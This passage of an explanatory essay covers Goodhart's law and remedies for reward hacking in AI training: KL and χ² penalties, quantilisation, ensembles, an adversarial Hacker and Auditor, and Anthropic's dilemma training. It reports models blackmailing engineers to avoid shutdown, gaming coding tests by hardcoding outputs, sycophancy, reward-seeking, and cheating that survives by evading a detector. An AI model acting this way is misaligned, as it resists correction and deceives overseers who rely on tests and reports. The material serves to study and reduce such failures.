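Several of Manheim's rules are meant to make gaming less rewarding. Designers can combine different measures, keep a measure secret, or decide how much each one counts only after the work is done. In the earlier example, the value of a worker's ten hours was the product of the hours spent on each of two tasks, so it was zero when the employer paid for only one task. Suppose the employer instead announces that a coin toss, after the work is finished, will decide which task to pay for. Putting all ten hours into one task then gives the worker an even chance of pay for ten hours or for none, while splitting the time evenly guarantees pay for five. The average pay is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the time evenly, and the value rises from 0 to 25.

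The coin toss doesn't encourage work on a third task left out of it, and a worker who enjoys a gamble will still put all their effort into one task. Workers may also think it unfair that their pay depends on luck. Manheim (2020) adds, in an earlier version of *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, that secrets tend not to last, because people see who gets rewarded and work out why.

Another rule is to try to game a measure before introducing it. The designers imagine that the scheme has already failed, ask how people beat it, and change the measure to block the methods they thought of. If the officials in Hanoi had done this, they might have realised that people could cut off a rat's tail without killing it. But blocking every trick with a new requirement can also stop people from finding better ways to do the job.

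Manheim supports these rules mostly with arguments and examples. Some have better evidence from elsewhere:

| Rule | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | More data to collect, and more measures to game | Chinese officials responded to new pollution criteria, but gave up growth and favoured monitored places |
| Keep measures secret, or set the weights afterwards | Seems unfair; feedback comes late; whoever sets the weights can play favourites | Mostly argument |
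| Check a random sample of results | Inspectors' time | The Indian trial of auditors supports honest checking; supervised retests in Chicago exposed cheating teachers |
| Try to game the measure before using it | Time; extra rules can rule out good methods | Some research on imagining failure in advance, though people often do it badly |
| Reward reaching a standard, not the highest score | Little reason to do better than the standard; effort collects around the line | Mixed: English waits fell, but Chinese growth figures bunched just above their targets |

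A standard can also make things worse for people whose conditions were already better than it required. Manheim cites rules that limited how many hours airline crews could be on duty. Airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could, so some crews may have worked longer than before.

Finally, an authority can keep measuring but attach no reward to the results, using them only to find out who needs help. Manheim recommends this where rewards would distort the work too much, but warns that such measures rarely stay harmless. In England, a short reading check meant to identify young children at risk of falling behind soon became a way to judge their teachers and schools. Removing the pressure also removes any good it was doing. Wales came close to this approach after 2001, when local authorities still collected every school's exam results and discussed them with the school,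 and its pupils fell behind those in England.

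## Which changes to training reduce proxy failure in AI systems?

AI developers can train the same model repeatedly and change the incentive each time, whereas governments can rarely try an incentive twice on the same people. Most of the developers' remedies are meant to limit the damage from flaws in the proxy M, while others are meant to find and repair those flaws.

### Staying close to known behaviour

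A reward model is most accurate on answers like the ones in its training data. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour, and train it to maximise

average M − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original behaviour and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(M/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point more than the other. If β is 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. If β is 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

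The KL penalty protects best against exploits that were rare in the original model's answers. Using an exploit every time requires a KL divergence of 13.8 if one in a million original answers used it, but only 2.3 if one in ten did. As Wahi points out, a small change in behaviour can do a lot of harm when the flaw is close to what the system already does.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail to prevent even very rare exploits if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose an ordinary answer scores above t with probability 1/t³. A system can raise its average score by at least 10 by increasing the probability of such answers to 10/t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, and the divergence it would require if high scores had an exponential tail instead, with probability exp(−t).

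| Score the system aims for | How often it needs that score | KL cost, power-law tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, the system can get the same gain in M for almost no penalty by aiming for even higher scores, but more rarely. It behaves as before nearly all the time, so the goal G hardly changes. The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of G. In that case, if G has no upper limit, developers can make G as high as they like by weakening the penalty.

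With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to make both M and KL large, which may still improve G, than to find the trick. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold KL near a target, because a system can then raise M further only by making its exploits more extreme or its other answers worse. Capping the score of any single answer would rule out the trick.

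They also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They found some high-scoring nonsense by searching for it, but it was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Future reward models may have heavier tails, and the errors in current ones probably aren't independent of G.

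### A penalty based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses its definition of a useful proxy to derive a different penalty. A proxy is useful if it has a positive correlation r with the goal under some reference behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. For typical drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The correlation gave no information about this case because human drivers almost never block slip roads.

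If both rises are in standard deviations under the reference behaviour, then

rise in G ≥ (1/r) × (rise in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new behaviour is from the reference. Dividing the frequency of each situation-action pair under the new behaviour by its frequency under the reference gives a ratio, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new behaviour, minus 1.

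If the correlation r is 0.8 and M has risen by 1, G has risen by at least 0.19 when χ² is 2, but may have fallen by as much as 0.25 when χ² is 4. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the system to maximise M minus a multiple of √χ², and use a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger.

This penalty grows much faster than KL as an exploit becomes rarer under the reference behaviour. If a system uses an exploit half the time and the reference behaviour uses it 1% of the time, √χ² is 4.9 and KL is 1.6. If the reference uses it 0.01% of the time, √χ² rises to 50 but KL rises only to 3.9. In the power-law example, scoring a million once in 100,000 answers makes √χ² about 10,000, so the system no longer gains from the trick.

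The usual KL penalty also compares only the choices a system makes in each situation, and small changes in those choices can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its individual doses, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues apply their penalty to the situations a system reaches as well as to its actions. (For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.)

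They tested this on five tasks with flawed proxies. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, the insulin proxy put too much weight on saving money, and the tomato-watering proxy gave the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant look wet. The chatbot task used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the goal. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

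| Task | Reference behaviour | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

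Either penalty is far better than none. The χ² penalty clearly beats the usual one on the insulin and tomato tasks, but its lead on the chatbot task is smaller than the variation between training runs. Caution can also limit improvement. In the pandemic task, a system that stayed near the reference behaviour achieved little of the improvement possible.

These results make both penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each by checking the true reward, which developers of a real system can't see. The guarantee also assumes that the system only does things that also occur in the reference behaviour.

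### Choosing at random from the best options

Laidlaw and colleagues mention another way to limit optimisation, quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks ordinary actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the very best. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so for any kind of harm,

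average harm ≤ (average harm of ordinary actions) / q

Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 does $1,000 of damage, an average of ten cents per action. In the worst case, the damaging actions score highest on the proxy. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 10% then does $1 of damage on average, and one that chooses from the top 1% does $10. A system that always took the highest-scoring action would do $1,000 of damage every time. The quantiliser's limit on average damage holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or whether the proxy is any good.

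Reducing q usually brings diminishing returns. In the hiring example, where ability and luck contribute equally to test scores, applicants chosen from the top 10% have an average G of 1.24, and those chosen from the top 1% have an average of 1.88. Reducing q from 10% to 1% therefore raises average G by about half and the possible harm tenfold.

If the proxy's errors are independent of the goal and have a much heavier tail than the goal does, a very small q doesn't bring even that gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average G falls back towards its ordinary level as q shrinks, as in the earlier example with power-law errors.

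Quantilisation offers little protection against common harms. If 10% of ordinary actions are harmful, a quantiliser choosing from the top 10% might choose only harmful ones. This protection also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. Ten choices, each from the top 10%, can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. Designers could apply the method to whole plans instead, but it would then find an excellent plan only if ordinary behaviour sometimes produced one.

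### Allowing for error in the proxy

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Suppose three models score an honest answer 6, 7 and 6, and score an exploit 10, 3 and 4. The first model alone would rank the exploit higher, but the honest answer has the higher average (6.3 against 5.7) and the higher minimum (6 against 3). The ensemble fails if the models share a flaw. If all three overrate long answers and score a long, empty one 10, 9 and 9, that answer beats the honest one on both average and minimum. Reward models trained on the same human judgements can easily share such flaws.

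In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tried an ensemble on the chatbot task. The ensemble raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, while Laidlaw and colleagues' method reached 16.51.

Liu and colleagues' own method considers every possible goal that has correlation r with the proxy, and trains the system to do as well as possible on the worst of them. They found an exact formula for this worst case:

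worst-case rise in G = r × (rise in M) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (rise in M)²)

In the earlier example, where r is 0.8, χ² is 2 and M rises by 1, this formula gives 0.20, almost the same as the 0.19 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. The difference can be larger when the system stays closer to the reference. If χ² is 1.2 instead, this formula gives 0.53 and theirs gives 0.43.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same five tasks. In the table, zero is the reference behaviour and one unit is one standard deviation of reward under that behaviour.

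| Task | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Worst-case training greatly improved the worst case on four tasks, but it lowered the true reward on three. That comparison favours the older method, whose settings again came from checking the true reward. Some of the improvement in the worst case came from estimating χ² more carefully. On the insulin task, this alone raised the older method's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8.

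All the worst cases are still below zero, so even the new method can't guarantee an improvement over the reference behaviour. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Under that assumption, its worst cases were above zero, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But this guarantee depended on the designers having listed every feature that might matter. When the goal could also include features missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of lockdowns, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

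Developers also have to guess r, and the results can depend heavily on the guess. On the tomato task, the true reward was 5.96 for the reference behaviour. With worst-case training, it was 8.24 when r was set to 0.4 and 6.65 at 0.6, but only 0.16 at 0.7.

### Training a cheat and a detector together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to find the flaws in a reward model before training begins. One language model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores by exploiting the reward model. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

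M + λ log A − β × KL

so it gains from high scores and loses when the Auditor becomes suspicious. The Auditor in turn learns from the Hacker's newest tricks, along with older ones that it had missed.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so Beigi and colleagues don't treat them all as cheating. They compare the activations of both the Hacker's answer and the answer people preferred with those of a rejected answer. They look for Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in a different way.

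They then stop training the Auditor and use it to train a new model, whose reward is M × A^γ, where γ sets how severely suspicion counts. Suppose γ is 1. A genuine answer with M = 8 and A = 0.9 earns 7.2, while an exploit with M = 12 and A = 0.2 earns 2.4. (This works only if scores are positive. A suspicious answer that scored −4 would earn −0.8, which is an improvement.)

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models tested. Sycophancy is how often the model failed to stick to a correct answer when the user disagreed. Code gaming means passing the visible tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

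| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
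| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble reduced cheating but also lost much of the gain in helpfulness. The Auditor reduced cheating further and kept nearly all of the gain. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped less, so the Auditor's benefit comes from more than the extra examples. It can also help with kinds of cheating it hadn't seen in training. Even so, the final model gamed its coding tests almost five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

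### When the detector becomes the target

Once developers reward a model for passing a detector, the detector's verdict becomes part of the proxy. The model can pass by behaving well or by cheating in ways the detector misses, and training reinforces both. Beigi and colleagues train their Hacker to cheat in this way, so they have to keep updating the Auditor during the first stage. They freeze it in the second stage, arguing that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. That seems reasonable if the model is about as capable as the Hacker and gets a similar amount of training, but a more capable model might find tricks that the Hacker never tried.

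Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a detector catches 95 of these cheats. Developers then penalise detected cheats during training. The 95 detectable cheats disappear, but the other five still earn full reward, so training makes that kind more common until there are 50 in every 1,000 attempts. Cheating has halved, which may be worthwhile, but the detector now catches none of it, so anyone relying on the detector would think the model had stopped cheating.

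Developers therefore need some tests that play no part in training, such as the hidden tests in the coding task. Choosing between finished models by their test results also optimises for the test to some extent. A company that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best audit result is partly selecting for faults that the audit misses. Keeping one audit back until after the choice avoids this.

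Anthropic has tried training a model on dilemmas similar to those used to test it. In an earlier study, the company put AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

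However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

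### Teaching reasons

Training generalised better with a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In the test, the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. About 3 million tokens of the advice data reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a broader audit.

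Training on the advice worked much better because Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of misbehaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

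Giving a model reasons may help because examples alone don't determine which objective it learns. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer in a thousand stories may have learned to respect people, or only to avoid blackmail in similar stories. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this by training models on documents about their intended behaviour before giving them examples of it. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first.

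The comparison between the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the advice also differed from the dilemmas in format and topics. The fall from 15% to 3% is better controlled, since the dilemmas were of the same kind and mainly the responses changed. But it was measured on the test that the training was modelled on, so it can't show how far the improvement carries over to other situations.

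### Does more varied training help?

More varied training often corrects narrow habits. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding software tools and more varied instructions to Claude's safety training substantially reduced its misbehaviour on the test, even though the model did not need the tools.

But varied training may also encourage a model to seek reward itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

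If a model makes 10,000 successful attempts in a single environment with one exploitable flaw, training can reinforce a habit of using that flaw up to 10,000 times. If developers spread the attempts over 1,000 environments with different flaws, training can reinforce each such habit only about ten times. But it can still reinforce a habit of working out what each grader rewards and supplying it up to 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* similarly describes an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. The variety needed follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate of reward-seeking multiplies the required variety by the same factor.

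Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour honest work over reward-seeking, because both strategies work across all of them. Where graders reward a shortcut, a reward-seeking model gains an advantage by taking it. Repairing the graders removes that advantage but doesn't favour honest work, because both strategies then earn the same reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that considers writing the expected test results into its code but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

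There is little direct evidence yet on how variety in training affects reward-seeking in real models. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 found that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but didn't compare varied training with narrow training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat that experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same growth. The two models differ in too many ways to tell whether variety explains the different results.
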